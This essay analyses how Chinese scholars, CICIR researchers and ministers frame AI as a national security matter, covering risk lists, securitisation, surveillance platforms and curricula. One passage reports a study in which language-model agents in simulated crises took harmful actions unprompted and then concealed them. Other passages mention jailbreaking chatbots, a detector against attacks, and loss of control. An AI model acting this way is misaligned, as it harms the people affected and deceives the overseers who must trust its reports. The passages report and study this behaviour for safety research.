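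Yang and Chen make the gap their first category and treat it almost entirely as one between China and the United States. They write that ChatGPT and Sora appeared first in America and that China is still at the stage of "following". They give more numbers here than anywhere else. China's share of the world's top AI researchers rose from 10 per cent in 2019 to 26 per cent in 2022, although the United States still attracted the most talent. Common Crawl, an American collection of web pages, grows by about 386 terabytes a month, more than the total size of most Chinese open datasets.

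Yang and Chen's figures support a less gloomy conclusion than the one they draw. A rise from 10 to 26 per cent in three years looks like catching up, although they don't say how many of these researchers work in China. Common Crawl is open, as they note, so Chinese developers can use it too. It is better evidence that China publishes little data of its own than that the West has a monopoly. Their point that Chinese chips are slower is harder to dismiss.

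Their first category, weak competitiveness, comes from having too little AI, while the other four (bias, cybercrime, unemployment and ideological harm) come from using it. A government that slowed AI down to deal with those four would make its competitiveness worse.

### Crime and war

Both lists include crime and describe much the same mechanism, in which AI lowers the skill and money a criminal needs. Huang and Yao cite Europol, the European Union's police agency, which judged ChatGPT useful to would-be criminals who can't write malicious code. They add that people can trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules and that it can write scams suited to a particular culture. Yang and Chen emphasise that AI makes attacks from abroad more frequent and harder to trace, and that people use forged images for fraud and bullying.

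Huang and Yao list liability as a separate problem. If somebody relies on an AI system's answer and an accident follows, it may be unclear whether the designer, the user or the company that maintains the system should pay. They refer to a US Supreme Court justice who suggested that the legal protection social networks have for users' posts might not cover text written by AI.

Only Huang and Yao's list has a category for war. They write that ChatGPT can be installed in drones to recognise targets, and can also connect battlefield sensors, advise commanders and manage supplies. They also write that generative AI will make cognitive warfare (attempts to change what people in an enemy country believe) more persuasive. Nearly all the hardware they describe is an advantage to the army that has it, so the danger to China is that another army will have it first. They report no trial or battle in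 which a system of this kind worked. Yang and Chen mention national defence once, as a reason to be competitive in AI.

### Machines that escape control

None of Huang and Yao's six categories covers an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people in charge of it, though they mention related ideas several times. They quote Elon Musk's warning that AI brings great danger, but then move on to regulation and privacy. They report the view that ChatGPT "may be the end of civilization" because people who rely on it will stop thinking critically. They also use "singularity", which Western writers often associate with machines that outgrow human understanding, to praise a technology that could help all humanity.

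Two passages come close to the question. In the section on war, they praise command systems "controlled by generative AI" for reacting faster and deciding better than traditional ones, but don't ask whether a commander could overrule such a system in time. In the section on jobs, they suggest that generative AI may become the "control console" and "core brain" of other technologies, but the consequence they draw from this is unemployment.

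Yang and Chen describe "derivative disasters" (*yansheng zaibian*), in which a fault in the AI itself spreads through connected networks, especially the internet of things, and causes serious damage in the physical world. They name drones, driverless cars and medical robots as systems whose design flaws could kill or injure people. The term shares its first word with Fang's "derivative security", and the reasoning is similar.

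Their example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. They say the system mistook the person for a plastic bag or some other drifting object and didn't brake in time. This is a failure in the first of the glossary's two senses, since the machine didn't do what people wanted. It is a poor example of the mechanism they describe, because the fault stayed in one car and didn't spread through a network. It also doesn't show people losing the ability to stop AI in general.

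Elsewhere, Yang and Chen use the word "uncontrollable" for the political risk that a model's training text will give its answers the wrong values. They also quote Xi Jinping's demand that AI be "safe, reliable and controllable", but they don't explain what control would require in practice.

### What the authors would do

Huang and Yao put development first. They want a national AI committee to stop too many agencies from sharing one job, a problem known in Chinese as "nine dragons managing the waters". They also want the government to pay for basic research through subsidies and tax breaks, set up trial sites for new uses, and train or recruit specialists.

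They then propose that China share its technology with developing countries, partly to break up what they see as an American-led alliance of democracies. China would found an organisation for cooperation on large models, whose members would agree to pool social data from several countries in one database. This is surprising, because they have just warned that foreign states can learn a country's secrets by combining its data. They say that experts from all the members would manage the database and keep it secure, but they don't explain how.

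The last proposals are legal. Companies would submit information about their training data to the government, and a review team would inspect and score their systems. The scores would affect the companies' credit ratings and taxes. New laws would set out which data companies may use and who is liable for harm. Huang and Yao warn that excessive limits would hold back model training.

They list unemployment as one of their six risks but propose nothing for people who lose their jobs. The training they recommend is for AI specialists. Yang and Chen propose an early-warning system for unemployment, job guidance and training, tax relief and a basic safety net for those who can't find work.

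Yang and Chen are also more willing to create institutions mainly to restrain AI. They want a dedicated regulator, a system for assessing risks and giving early warning, and a national expert committee that includes representatives of the public. They also propose measures to protect data at every stage from collection to sharing and to trace the origin of AI-made content. But they also want a national effort to develop AI faster, and they call their approach to regulation "inclusive and prudent".

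Neither set of remedies includes a way to shut down a misbehaving system or a test of whether people could do so. For the Uber accident, the closest measures are general research on system security and standards for safe technology.

### Borrowed evidence

Both later articles depend heavily on foreign sources for facts about what AI does. Huang and Yao draw on OpenAI, Goldman Sachs, Europol, NATO's ideas about cognitive warfare, and a Japanese survey in which nearly 70 per cent wanted stricter regulation. Yang and Chen's best-sourced category is ideology, where they cite the Brookings Institution (an American think tank) and a study of political bias by researchers at two American universities and one Chinese one. Most of the Western sources concern effects on workers, voters or crime victims, and the Chinese authors add the argument that these effects threaten the state.

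There is much less evidence about China itself. Huang and Yao say that China lacks researchers who can develop large models, and they put the shortage of "relevant talents" at nearly 30 million. That figure must include many workers who aren't researchers, but they don't say which.

Some claims also seem to have become firmer as scholars repeated them. Huang Zhong (2019), in *人工智能与未来十年的国际关系* ("Artificial Intelligence and International Relations in the Next Ten Years"), predicted that AI would make Western countries more willing to go to war with small and medium-sized ones. Four years later, Huang and Yao wrote that, according to "some studies", the United States and other Western countries *had become* more willing to start regional wars. They may have meant other studies, but if they were citing the 2019 article, they reported its prediction as a finding without any new evidence.

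### Before and after ChatGPT

Huang Zhong's abstract also illustrates what Chinese scholars worried about before ChatGPT. It covers a possible economic crisis, an arms race, terrorism, nuclear proliferation and new forms of propaganda between the West and other countries. Huang and Yao's 2023 list includes propaganda and military rivalry but not terrorism or nuclear proliferation, and they suggest that AI could help countries avoid economic crises.

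Some of the vocabulary also stayed the same. In *Advances in AI Technology and Evolution of the International System*, an undated article in English, Feng writes that AI has "crossed the threshold of industrialization" and that countries regard it as a driver of a new technological revolution. Huang and Yao use the same phrase and make the same point about a revolution. They also call AI a "systemic variable in the international system", a description that has little to do with chatbots.

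ChatGPT changed how several of the threats were supposed to work. Office workers joined factory workers among those at risk. Data could now leave the country through an ordinary conversation, and anyone could produce a convincing forgery, which had previously taken skill or money. The success of an American product also made China's position look weaker. According to *ChatGPT as a security threat*, a peer-reviewed article on the rivalry between the two countries, ChatGPT caused anxiety in China about losing ground and about threats to ideology and the regime. Yang and Chen list competitiveness first, which is consistent with this, although Huang and Yao, who wrote much closer to ChatGPT's release, put competition third.

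The Ministry of State Security published its own list in November 2023. According to Global Times' *Chinese authority warns AI may greatly alter national security landscape* (2023), it named data theft, cyber-attacks, economic security, "data poisoning" and military security. Akin Gump's *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a law firm's summary, gives nearly the same risks and mentions better laws as the first remedy. The ministry's list overlaps with both academic lists on data, crime and the economy. The reported items don't include AI that escapes human control.

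Chinese writers knew about that fear well before 2022. A think tank's white paper, translated in DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019), traces public concern about AI from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics in 1942 to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk in 2017. Huang and Yao quote Musk themselves, so they probably knew of the fear when they left it off their list. They were writing about a chatbot that answered questions, and may not have thought of it as able to act on its own.

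By 2026 AI systems could act as agents, and Feng and Lu, who wrote the 2018 article together, had taken up somewhat different subjects. In *Global AI Governance Is Being Disrupted by Rapid Technological Iteration*, Feng (2026) describes an "era of AI agents" in which capabilities have spread from the digital world to robots, cars and health care, and warns that armies have built large language models into their command systems. Lu wrote the opening essay of *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("The Misuse of AI by Non-State Actors and Its Impact on International Security"), a March 2026 Tsinghua University report on how terrorists and criminal groups could use advanced AI.

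## What CICIR's researchers say about AI

The lists of 2018 to 2024 came from scholars at some distance from the security services. CICIR is much closer, through its tie to the Ministry of State Security, and its researchers' texts of 2024 and 2025 pay more attention to what the state should be able to do. Each text treats AI differently, as evidence for the doctrine, a source of danger, a tool for monitoring other dangers, or the object of a long contest with the United States.

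CSIS credits CICIR with significant influence on how China's leaders think about foreign policy. Much of AI policy is domestic, so this assessment is weaker evidence that CICIR influences how China regulates its own models.

### A case for the doctrine

Yang Mingjie (2024) of CICIR wrote *从人工智能治理看总体国家安全观的理论贡献* (roughly, "The Theoretical Contribution of the Holistic National Security Concept, Seen from AI Governance") for the third issue of *World Economics and Politics* in 2024. The journal had invited six experts to write about the doctrine on its tenth anniversary. The editors also wanted to help establish national security studies as a discipline.

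The title presents AI governance as evidence of the doctrine's value. A scholar could instead ask how best to govern AI and then whether the doctrine helps, but an article for an anniversary issue was unlikely to take that approach. The journal's catalogue entry has the editors' note in place of an abstract, so it doesn't show which contribution Yang Mingjie has in mind.

AI is a convenient example for a doctrine that treats all fields of security as connected. A labour ministry would notice layoffs and a network regulator would notice a hacked model, but neither would necessarily see that both came from the same product. This is a good reason for agencies to share information, but it isn't yet a contribution to theory, since many people who have never heard of the doctrine also think that AI's effects cross departmental lines. To contribute to theory, the doctrine would have to help predict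 which harms spread from one field to another and which do not.

### Li Yan's two steps

Li Yan directs CICIR's institute for science, technology and cyber security. Her article *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2024) appeared in a technical journal published by a research institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence electronics company. (The website China-US Focus also carries articles by another Li Yan at CICIR, the director of its President's Office, who writes about American politics.) The article divides the subject into two problems.

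The first is *anquangan*, "sense of security". In everyday Chinese the word means feeling safe, but Li Yan uses it to mean understanding why AI concerns the state and how AI and its uses affect national security. Li Yan says scholars and officials have to work this out and explain it.

The second is *anquanhua*, "securitisation", which she uses for the practical problem of protecting national security where AI is involved. She emphasises designing and controlling a process that should produce capacity, meaning the state's ability to act effectively in a particular field.

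Cloned voices can illustrate the two steps. First, an analyst traces how a forged phone call could become a national matter, for example because a caller who sounds like a minister orders an official to release documents. Second, the government checks whether it could do anything about such a call. It would need software that detects forgeries, a rule that officials confirm unusual orders by another route, and someone they can report the attempt to, and it could lack all of these even if it understood the danger.

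Li Yan writes that officials have begun to act before scholars have sorted out and justified what those officials are doing, and that few frameworks offer practical guidance. She tries to build one by combining national security theory with the special features of governing new technologies. By her standard, Huang and Yao complete only the first step when they list a danger, such as unemployment, without naming a remedy.

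However, Li Yan asks only *why* AI concerns national security, not whether a particular AI problem does. A hiring program that unfairly rejects older applicants is a real problem, but a labour regulator could probably handle it. Between her two steps, she leaves out deciding whether the security agencies should deal with a problem at all.

### Securitisation in Copenhagen and Beijing

In international relations, "securitisation" usually refers to a theory from a group of scholars known as the Copenhagen School. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out most fully in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*.

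In their account, an issue becomes a security matter when a leader, or someone else with authority, declares that something valuable, such as the state or the nation, faces a threat to its existence, and the audience accepts this. The leader can then take emergency measures that normal politics would forbid. If the audience doesn't accept the declaration, it is only an attempt, which the theory calls a "securitising move". Whether the threat is real is a separate question. Wæver generally thought it better to return issues to ordinary politics.

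Li Yan's term, *anquanhua*, is also the standard Chinese translation of the Copenhagen School's "securitization". But the suffix *hua* works much like the English "-ise", so the word can simply mean "making secure". The journal's English abstract translates it once as "security" and once as "securitization".

A government can securitise an issue in one sense without doing so in the other. Suppose a government declares that forged videos threaten the nation's survival, the public agrees, and parliament passes an emergency law, but nobody can tell a forged video from a real one. The Copenhagen School would say that the government had securitised the issue, but by Li Yan's standard it would have barely started. Suppose instead that civil servants spend five years quietly writing technical standards and training inspectors. This would build the capacity Li Yan wants, but the Copenhagen School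 would call it normal politics.

So a reader who knows the Western theory could easily misread her title as an admission that Chinese scholars are making AI into a threat by describing it as one. Zeng (2021), a political scientist at Lancaster University, makes a similar argument about the central government in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*. Zeng uses securitisation as a framework to study official Chinese statements about AI, and argues that the government is securitising AI to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public.

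Zeng's account implies that a CICIR researcher who explains why AI matters to national security could be one of the intellectuals the government is mobilising, while Li Yan's implies that the researcher is describing a connection that already exists. Both could be true, because a government can exploit a real danger to mobilise people. But Li Yan's approach offers no way to examine who benefits when officials treat AI as a security matter, which is the question the Copenhagen theory is most useful for.

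She does raise that question about the United States. East View Press' *AI for Good* reprints comments she made to People's Daily Online, the website of the Party's main newspaper. She says that Washington sees AI leadership as central to its global position. In her account, attempts to block trade and technical exchanges have met opposition at home and abroad, so some Americans have turned to portraying China's AI industry as a threat. This comes very close to describing a securitising move, though she applies the description only to the United States.

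### The essay of December 2024

The most wide-ranging CICIR text on AI from these years is a December 2024 essay in the journal *Contemporary China and World*. Its author heads the office of the CICIR-hosted research centre for the holistic national security concept. This account follows the English summary in *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

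The office head describes AI as the newest, most dynamic and most prominent domain of national security, although other Chinese scholars dispute whether it is a separate domain at all. The essay covers six risks:

- adversarial attacks, such as the altered stop sign in Ji's lecture
- lack of explainability, meaning that people can't work out why a model gave a particular answer
- deepfakes, or convincing forged images, sound and video
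- the use of AI as a weapon in cyber-attacks
- disruption of society
- slower development of AI in China than in other countries

In Fang's terms, adversarial attacks and unexplainable answers are endogenous problems, while forgeries, cyber-attacks and social disruption cause harm outside the system. Falling behind in AI fits neither category, because it can happen even if no AI system goes wrong. Yang and Chen had put the same worry at the top of their list earlier that year.

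The office head also acknowledges that scientific innovations could trigger catastrophes. The essay recommends making AI more interpretable, taking legal action against AI-driven cyber-attacks, involving several kinds of organisation in oversight, and preventing the misuse of AI in high-risk fields such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

These proposals address some of the risks better than others. Interpretability addresses the complaint about explainability and might help engineers find the weaknesses that adversarial attacks exploit. Legal action is meant for cyber-attacks, but it would do little against a hacker who works for a foreign government and stays out of reach of Chinese courts. Concordia AI mentions no specific remedy for deepfakes or social disruption.

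The essay follows the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and proposes an international institution for AI governance under the United Nations. A month later Ding Xuexiang, China's executive vice-premier, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the UN should have the central role in governing AI, and praised its record on nuclear and biological matters. The essay and the speech may both repeat the 2023 position, so their resemblance doesn't show that the think tank influenced the speech.

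### Developing and governing at the same time

The office head considers "development first, governance later" untenable. The phrase recalls "pollute first, clean up later", a common Chinese description of countries that industrialise and deal with the damage afterwards. The objection is stronger for AI than for pollution if AI can cause catastrophes, because a government can't undo an epidemic started with a model's help in the way it may be able to clean up a river twenty years late.

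The essay's alternative is to keep developing the technology while strengthening governance early. Ding made a similar argument at Davos, comparing AI to a car on a motorway whose driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work.

His comparison works well for a single car, but in a race, a driver who stops to check the brakes may lose. The office head counts slow development as a security risk, so the essay contains reasons both to pause and to continue. If a Chinese company's powerful new model fails a safety test when an American rival is a month from releasing something similar, "early governance" suggests holding the model back, while the fear of falling behind suggests releasing it. Concordia AI reports no threshold at which early governance should take priority.

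Still, the rejection rules out the position that regulators should wait until the industry has matured. Its emphasis also differs from that of Huang and Yao, who put development first and warned against excessive limits on training.

The essay also predicts that AI safety will be a "key area of work for the next five years", because the Third Plenum included it in its decision of July 2024. Events in the first few months supported this. According to Concordia AI, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 published a draft plan in January 2025 covering 24 current and future standards. On 25 February the government released a revised national emergency plan that lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, along with animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Three days later, the Politburo held a study session that placed AI risks under public security, alongside food safety and disaster prevention.

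Progress on legislation was slower. In March 2025, the standing committee of China's parliament promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI. Officials were clearly paying attention, but plans and study sessions do not amount to the capacity to act that Li Yan describes.

### Weapons and interpretability

Keeping AI from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons is harder than banning a list of questions, because a student, a factory engineer and a poisoner may all ask how to make the same compound. Refusing all three would make a model much less useful for chemistry, but answering them all would help the poisoner.

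Chinese researchers were working on this problem at about the time of the essay. Concordia AI describes a February 2025 paper in which researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained a model on chemical requests divided into legitimate and harmful ones. They report that it outperformed leading models by keeping strong safeguards without losing usefulness. Such training teaches a model to separate typical legitimate requests from typical harmful ones, but it can't reveal who is really asking, so controls on users and on dangerous materials would still matter.

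The other proposal, interpretability, means studying what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. A January 2025 paper from Xi'an Jiaotong University, also in Concordia AI's newsletter, illustrates what this can achieve. In models that process both pictures and text, the researchers found that certain "attention heads", small components that determine which parts of the input affect one another, respond to unsafe prompts before the model has written anything. They built a detector that uses those heads' activity to flag such prompts. It cut the success rate of attacks from 80 per cent to under 5 per cent, and the model remained useful for ordinary requests.

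The detector improves safety with only a very partial understanding of the model. It can recognise a suspicious prompt, but it doesn't explain why the model would have answered as it did. An official who wants to know why a model denied someone a loan needs that kind of explanation, and a call for "more interpretability" could lead to plenty of detection tools without providing it.

### No explicit scenario of lost control

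Concordia AI notes that the essay doesn't explicitly address loss of control. The essay repeats the usual official demand that AI be "safe, reliable, and controllable", but "controllable" is too ambiguous to show whether this demand covers loss of control.

The finding rests on Concordia AI's reading alone. There is some reason to trust it, because the organisation specialises in risks from advanced AI and would have had good reason to mention such a scenario if it had found one. The word "explicitly" also does not rule out indirect references. The office head writes of scientific innovations that trigger catastrophes, which could include a system that escapes its operators but could also mean something else, such as a new pathogen.

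The omission is more noticeable because other writers with links to the state were discussing loss of control. TC260's September 2024 framework covered AI that becomes uncontrollable. In commentaries that followed in the journal *China Information Security*, a researcher at the government's information security evaluation centre drew attention to the framework's provisions on preventing loss of human control. Experts at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory, called catastrophic AI risks "unknown unknowns" and quoted warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. Li Yan herself discussed loss of control in a 2025 interview. An author at CICIR could therefore have included it without breaking a taboo.

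Leaving it out matters in practice because a policy against misuse is aimed at people with bad intentions, and a system can do serious harm even when nobody intends it. *Nuclear Deployed* (2025), whose authors include researchers at Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, tested 12 leading language models as agents in simulated crises such as wars and pandemics. According to Concordia AI's summary of the 14,400 runs, many models chose harmful actions on their own and then tried to cover them up, and models that reasoned better were often more prone to deception. Because the crises were simulated, the figures don't show how often a deployed system would behave this way. But the simulations involved the kind of weapons and emergencies that the office head worries about, and nobody in them had asked the model to do harm.

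### Fu Xiaoqiang's monitoring platform

In 2025 Fu, the CICIR vice-president who explained the doctrine's "one-five-five" formula, proposed using AI to protect national security, according to Lau's digest of Chinese policy writing for China Policy (2025).

Fu wants the Central National Security Commission to coordinate more closely with another Party body, the Central Science and Technology Commission, which Ding heads. By combining their resources, the two commissions would centralise control over industry, universities, finance and companies. They could then build a big-data platform that connects the domains of security, and use AI to monitor them all in real time, 24 hours a day.

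The general idea of using technology to strengthen national security has official support. In *AI Empowerment of National Security*, Zhu quotes the Third Plenum's call to "promote technological empowerment for national security". Fang's scheme calls the use of AI for this purpose "AI for security".

The proposal follows naturally from the doctrine. If trouble spreads between fields, an agency that watches only one of them will notice it late. A rise in grain prices, a run on a small bank and a burst of angry messages online may each look minor, but a system that detects all three in the same city on the same day could warn officials before a protest begins. People in that city might not feel safer as a result. Lau remarks in the digest that security concerns now permeate daily life in China and blur the line between state security and the surveillance of society.

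The platform could also produce far more false alarms than correct ones, because real threats are rare. Suppose it examines a million events a day, of which ten are real threats. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the harmless events. It would produce about 10,000 false alarms along with the nine correct ones, so roughly one alarm in 1,100 would be real. Officials would have to investigate thousands of innocent people and firms or ignore alarms. Connecting more domains could improve the accuracy, but it would also add many more harmless events to check.

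The platform would be an AI system with the weaknesses that the December 2024 essay describes. An opponent could feed it misleading data to make it overlook a real threat. If nobody could explain its warnings, an official would have to accept or reject them without understanding the reasons for them. A central store of data from finance, industry and universities would also be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Lau's short account of the proposal mentions no safeguards against these risks.

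### A "protracted war" with the United States

Li Yan's *America's Genesis Mission* (December 2025), an English-language article, is about the contest for leadership in AI. President Donald Trump signed an order on 24 November 2025 launching the Genesis Mission, a plan to combine federal scientific data, national laboratories' computing power and automated experiments on one platform. The American government compared it to the Manhattan Project.

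Li Yan thinks the comparison is wrong, mainly because AI is so different from the atomic bomb. Building the bomb meant solving a specific set of problems in physics and engineering, so a government could concentrate its resources on one breakthrough. AI advances through repeated improvements in data, algorithms and computing power, and its value comes from use throughout society. Its development is also unpredictable, and she argues that relying on a central national platform would mean underestimating how decentralised innovation is.

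She expects a "protracted war", a phrase that Chinese readers associate with Mao Zedong's 1938 lectures on how a weaker China could outlast Japan. As evidence that China can compete, she cites the progress of open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen despite American restrictions on advanced chips. She also lists three obstacles for Washington: cuts to federal research funding under a president with limited time in office, AI's heavy demand for electricity from an ageing grid, and the difficulty of getting agencies, universities and companies to share data and intellectual property.

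Some of this is persuasive, especially the point about chips, since Chinese developers did produce strong models with less computing power. Other parts are harder to reconcile. She writes that technology, talent and capital now "move freely", but her article refers three times to restrictions on chips. She also says the order acknowledges that American science lags behind China's, although she has already said that the order names no specific country.

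Her criticisms of the American platform apply just as well to Fu's. He too wants to bring government, universities, finance and companies together under central direction, and they may be no more willing to share their data in China than in the United States. The Party has more power to compel them, which could solve the problem of access but not the one Li Yan considers more basic, that people at the centre can't foresee where useful ideas will come from. But a monitoring system needs fewer new ideas than a research programme, so Fu could reasonably answer that the comparison is only partly fair.

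In an article for an international audience at the end of 2025, Li Yan presented AI as a competition in which China could take its time. The article contains nothing about accidents, misuse or loss of control.

### CICIR and its ministry in 2026

According to CISS (2026), experts from CICIR attended a forum on AI and international security at Tsinghua University on 14 January 2026. The nearly 30 participants, including some from the National Defense University and several civilian universities, discussed the military use of AI, among other subjects.

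Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, made a more detailed statement in September in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen listed six major risks, beginning with threats to political, institutional and ideological security. Chen also named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find software flaws and write malicious code, but he didn't accuse anyone of using either model against China.

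Like the CICIR essay of December 2024, the ministry is concerned about cyber-attacks and, as Cowhig (2026) reports on a translation blog, the use of AI to create weapons. In 2024 the office head had treated cyber-attacks as one general danger among several, whereas Chen could point to particular products and predict a contest of "AI versus AI". Chen's remedy is also close to Li Yan's idea of securitisation. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks to be built quickly, so that the technology could develop in a healthy and orderly way.

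## Teaching materials and the question of whether AI is a security domain of its own

Someone who teaches national security to undergraduates needs a fixed list of topics, and so has to decide whether AI gets its own lecture or a few minutes in every lecture. A CICIR researcher doesn't have to make this choice, and can treat AI as a source of danger in one article and as a monitoring tool in the next. The state cares how teachers decide because it made national security a compulsory subject and maintains the official list of security fields.

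### How the discipline began

*立足中国，面向世界* ("Based in China and Embracing the World"), a 2022 paper by Tang Shiqi, Yu Tiejun and Qi Haotian of Peking University, describes the founding of national security studies as a discipline. The Ministry of Education announced in April 2018 that it would create a first-level discipline in the subject. On 30 December 2020, the ministry and the State Council's Academic Degrees Committee established it in a new category for interdisciplinary subjects. The only other discipline in the category when it opened was integrated circuit science and engineering, the study of chips.

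Several universities had already started programmes inside older subjects. The University of International Relations taught national security under political science and Southwest University of Political Science and Law taught it under law, while Nanjing University offered "national security data management" under library and archive studies. Tang and his co-authors want the new discipline to stop being such a mixture and become more like architecture, which borrows from mechanics, materials science and art but has its own standards for a good building. They admit that scholars still disagree about its foundations, and they advise waiting before dividing it into branches. Their examples of specialised topics include food, biology, networks and data, but not AI.

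Xiao Xi, who heads the School of Public Diplomacy and the National Institute of Development Security at Jilin University, is one of the people shaping the discipline. According to Lau, Xiao was among the first members of the Academic Degrees Committee's review group for national security studies, and agencies in Beijing and the provincial Party have endorsed more than 40 of Xiao's reports.

According to a 2022 article translated by CSIS, CICIR also trains doctoral students in the discipline and founded the journal *National Security Research*, in which the Peking University article appeared. The translated article is about a new official study outline of the holistic doctrine, which it welcomes as an "easterly wind" for the new discipline. Mo (2022), in *CPC book lauds holistic view of national security*, reports that the Party's propaganda department and the Central National Security Commission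 organised the outline's compilation. So the organisations that promote the doctrine also train some of the scholars who will teach and study it.

### What students have to learn

The Ministry of Education's 2020 guidelines require every university to offer a general course in national security worth at least one credit. Primary, junior secondary and senior secondary schools must each provide at least 32 class hours, normally within other subjects. Teachers also record pupils' attitudes and behaviour in these lessons, and the record goes into each pupil's file.

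The ministry briefly describes what each field of security covers, what threatens it and how to protect it. Science and technology security, for example, covers researchers, equipment, research and the use of its results. The threats are foreign control of core technologies and too little original innovation, and the remedies are training and breakthroughs in key technologies.

AI has no such entry, and the main text doesn't mention it. It appears under military security in an appendix of teaching points, where the ministry writes that struggle is becoming sharper and more complex in "new security fields" such as space, cyberspace and AI. The ministry reserves this point for university students. The threat it describes comes from a rival military rather than from AI systems malfunctioning.

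Two other points in the appendix relate more closely to the dangers of the technology itself. University students learn to guard against its "double-edged sword" effect, and senior secondary pupils learn that scientific data and resources are at risk of *shikong*, the usual word for loss of control. But the second point appears next to one on intellectual property and secrecy, so it probably concerns data leaking out of Chinese control.

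Students can find a definition of AI security in computer science. In their chapter for Fang's English-language book, Gu and colleagues write that "any vulnerable parts would cause security problems in such a complicated system". They list risks under the familiar five components, from data to operation. The chapter explains how a system fails but not why its failure should concern the state, while the ministry's guidelines do the reverse.

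### How the list grew

When Xi introduced the doctrine in April 2014, he named 11 fields: political, territorial, military, economic, cultural, social, technological, information, ecological, resource and nuclear security. The National Security Law of July 2015 also set out tasks for 11 fields.

By 2020 the guidelines listed 12 security fields. The ministry had renamed "information" security "network" security and added China's interests overseas. It also named four "new-type" fields (space, the deep sea, the polar regions and biology) and left room for more with the word *deng* ("and so on"), but it did not name AI. An October 2020 article on a Party website suggests that this omission was not limited to schools. It goes through Xi's remarks on risk field by field and has a paragraph on biosecurity but none on AI.

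AI was on the list of security fields by April 2022, when Chen Wenqing (2022), then minister of state security, named 20 fields in an article for *Qiushi*. Four of them (finance, food, data and AI) were not in the guidelines. Chen also ran the daily work of the Central National Security Commission's office, so his list carries more weight than a scholar's would. He wrote that the list would keep changing as society developed.

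Judging by these texts, the change came between 2020 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, but they don't show who decided on it or why. The new status wasn't a complete break, since the guidelines' appendix on military affairs had already called AI a "new security field."

### AI as a domain beside space and the deep sea

Chen Wenqing's article supports the view that AI is a domain of its own. Elsewhere in the article, he groups AI with networks, data, biology, space, the deep sea and the polar regions as "new-type fields" in which he says China has become better at protecting itself. The head of the research centre's office at CICIR went further in the December 2024 essay, calling AI the newest and most prominent domain.

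The case for this view depends on what the new fields have in common. The ministry's guidelines describe them as a new focus of future international competition, in which China faces technical challenges and must help make international rules. They recommend planning from the top, faster training of specialists and more international cooperation. AI fits this description well. Countries compete over it, and its international rules are unsettled, so a government that waits may have to accept rules that others have written.

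The comparison with space, the deep sea and the poles has another weakness. Those are places, so officials can usually tell whether an activity belongs there, whereas AI is software that people use in banks, hospitals, power stations and armies. If a hospital's diagnostic system fails, it isn't obvious whether to classify the failure under AI, health or the network the system runs on.

Biology is a better comparison, because its dangers also span several fields. The guidelines name biology as a new field but also list epidemics among the threats to social security, ecological security and China's interests overseas. The ministry evidently saw no contradiction in making biology a separate field while teaching its dangers under several others, and it could do the same with AI.

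### AI as a factor in every domain

Xiao's account of AI points towards the other view. As Lau summarises it, AI affects state security deeply because it is fast, versatile and easy to adapt to different sectors. In war it lowers costs, guides unmanned weapons, gathers intelligence and makes physical combat, information warfare and attempts to influence what people think harder to separate. In politics it shifts power towards transnational technology companies, which rival states and form networks that states cannot control. It also raises ethical problems in research, the media and law.

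Xiao proposes similarly broad remedies: stronger technology, better governance, public education about AI and a global framework. They would suit almost any of these dangers, so it is hard to tell what officials should do first. Xiao describes a group of companies, rather than a machine, as beyond the state's control.

Zhang Zhenyuan and Zhang Fuli (2024), two legal scholars, offer a more developed theory in *人工智能发展的系统性风险治理* (roughly, "Governing the Systemic Risk of AI Development"). They begin by observing that AI strengthens chain reactions, in which one risk replicates or spreads to another part of society. They argue that existing research is poorly suited to dealing with these chain reactions because researchers divide risks into types, look for technical solutions and rely on values such as fairness to guide prevention.

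They accept that this approach is useful, but say it lacks a concept for the underlying risk that connects the types. They see three consequences: researchers who study different types have no common measure for comparing them, their proposals can't deal with public security and national security together, and measures against internal and external risks don't form a joint response.

Their alternative is "systemic risk", which they derive from the holistic doctrine and study at three levels: the elements of the system, the way people observe it, and its movement over time. They then propose three changes:

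- Replace separate types of risk with "node risks", so that each risk is a point in a network and officials can compare it with the others.
- Judge technical measures by how things are connected as well as by whether each one does its job.
- Combine values with "system balance", so that the whole can absorb a shock.

The first change matters most. Officials using the old approach ask what kind of risk a faulty system poses, and the new approach adds the questions of what the system depends on and what depends on it.

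### Following a failure from node to node

An imaginary power cut can illustrate the difference. Suppose a province uses AI to forecast how much electricity people will need:

1. A faulty sensor feeds the system temperatures that are too low, so on a hot day it forecasts too little demand.
2. The grid operator relies on the forecast and starts too few power stations. In the evening it has to cut off part of a city.
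3. Batteries at the mobile phone masts run down. People can't pay with their phones, and shops close.
4. Someone uses AI to forge a recording in which an official says that the government saved the power for richer districts. It spreads wherever phones still work.
5. Angry residents gather outside a government building, and the authorities now have a problem of social stability.

If each type of risk is treated separately, these events are a data fault, an energy shortage, a telecommunications failure, a piece of disinformation and a protest. Five agencies might each handle one, and none looks like a national emergency by itself.

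With node risks, the officials look at the four links between these events. If each event has an even chance of causing the next, a bad forecast leads to a protest one time in 16. Halving the chance at any one link halves the overall chance, to one in 32. So the agencies should start with the link that is cheapest to weaken, even if the fix has nothing to do with AI, perhaps by buying bigger batteries for the phone masts.

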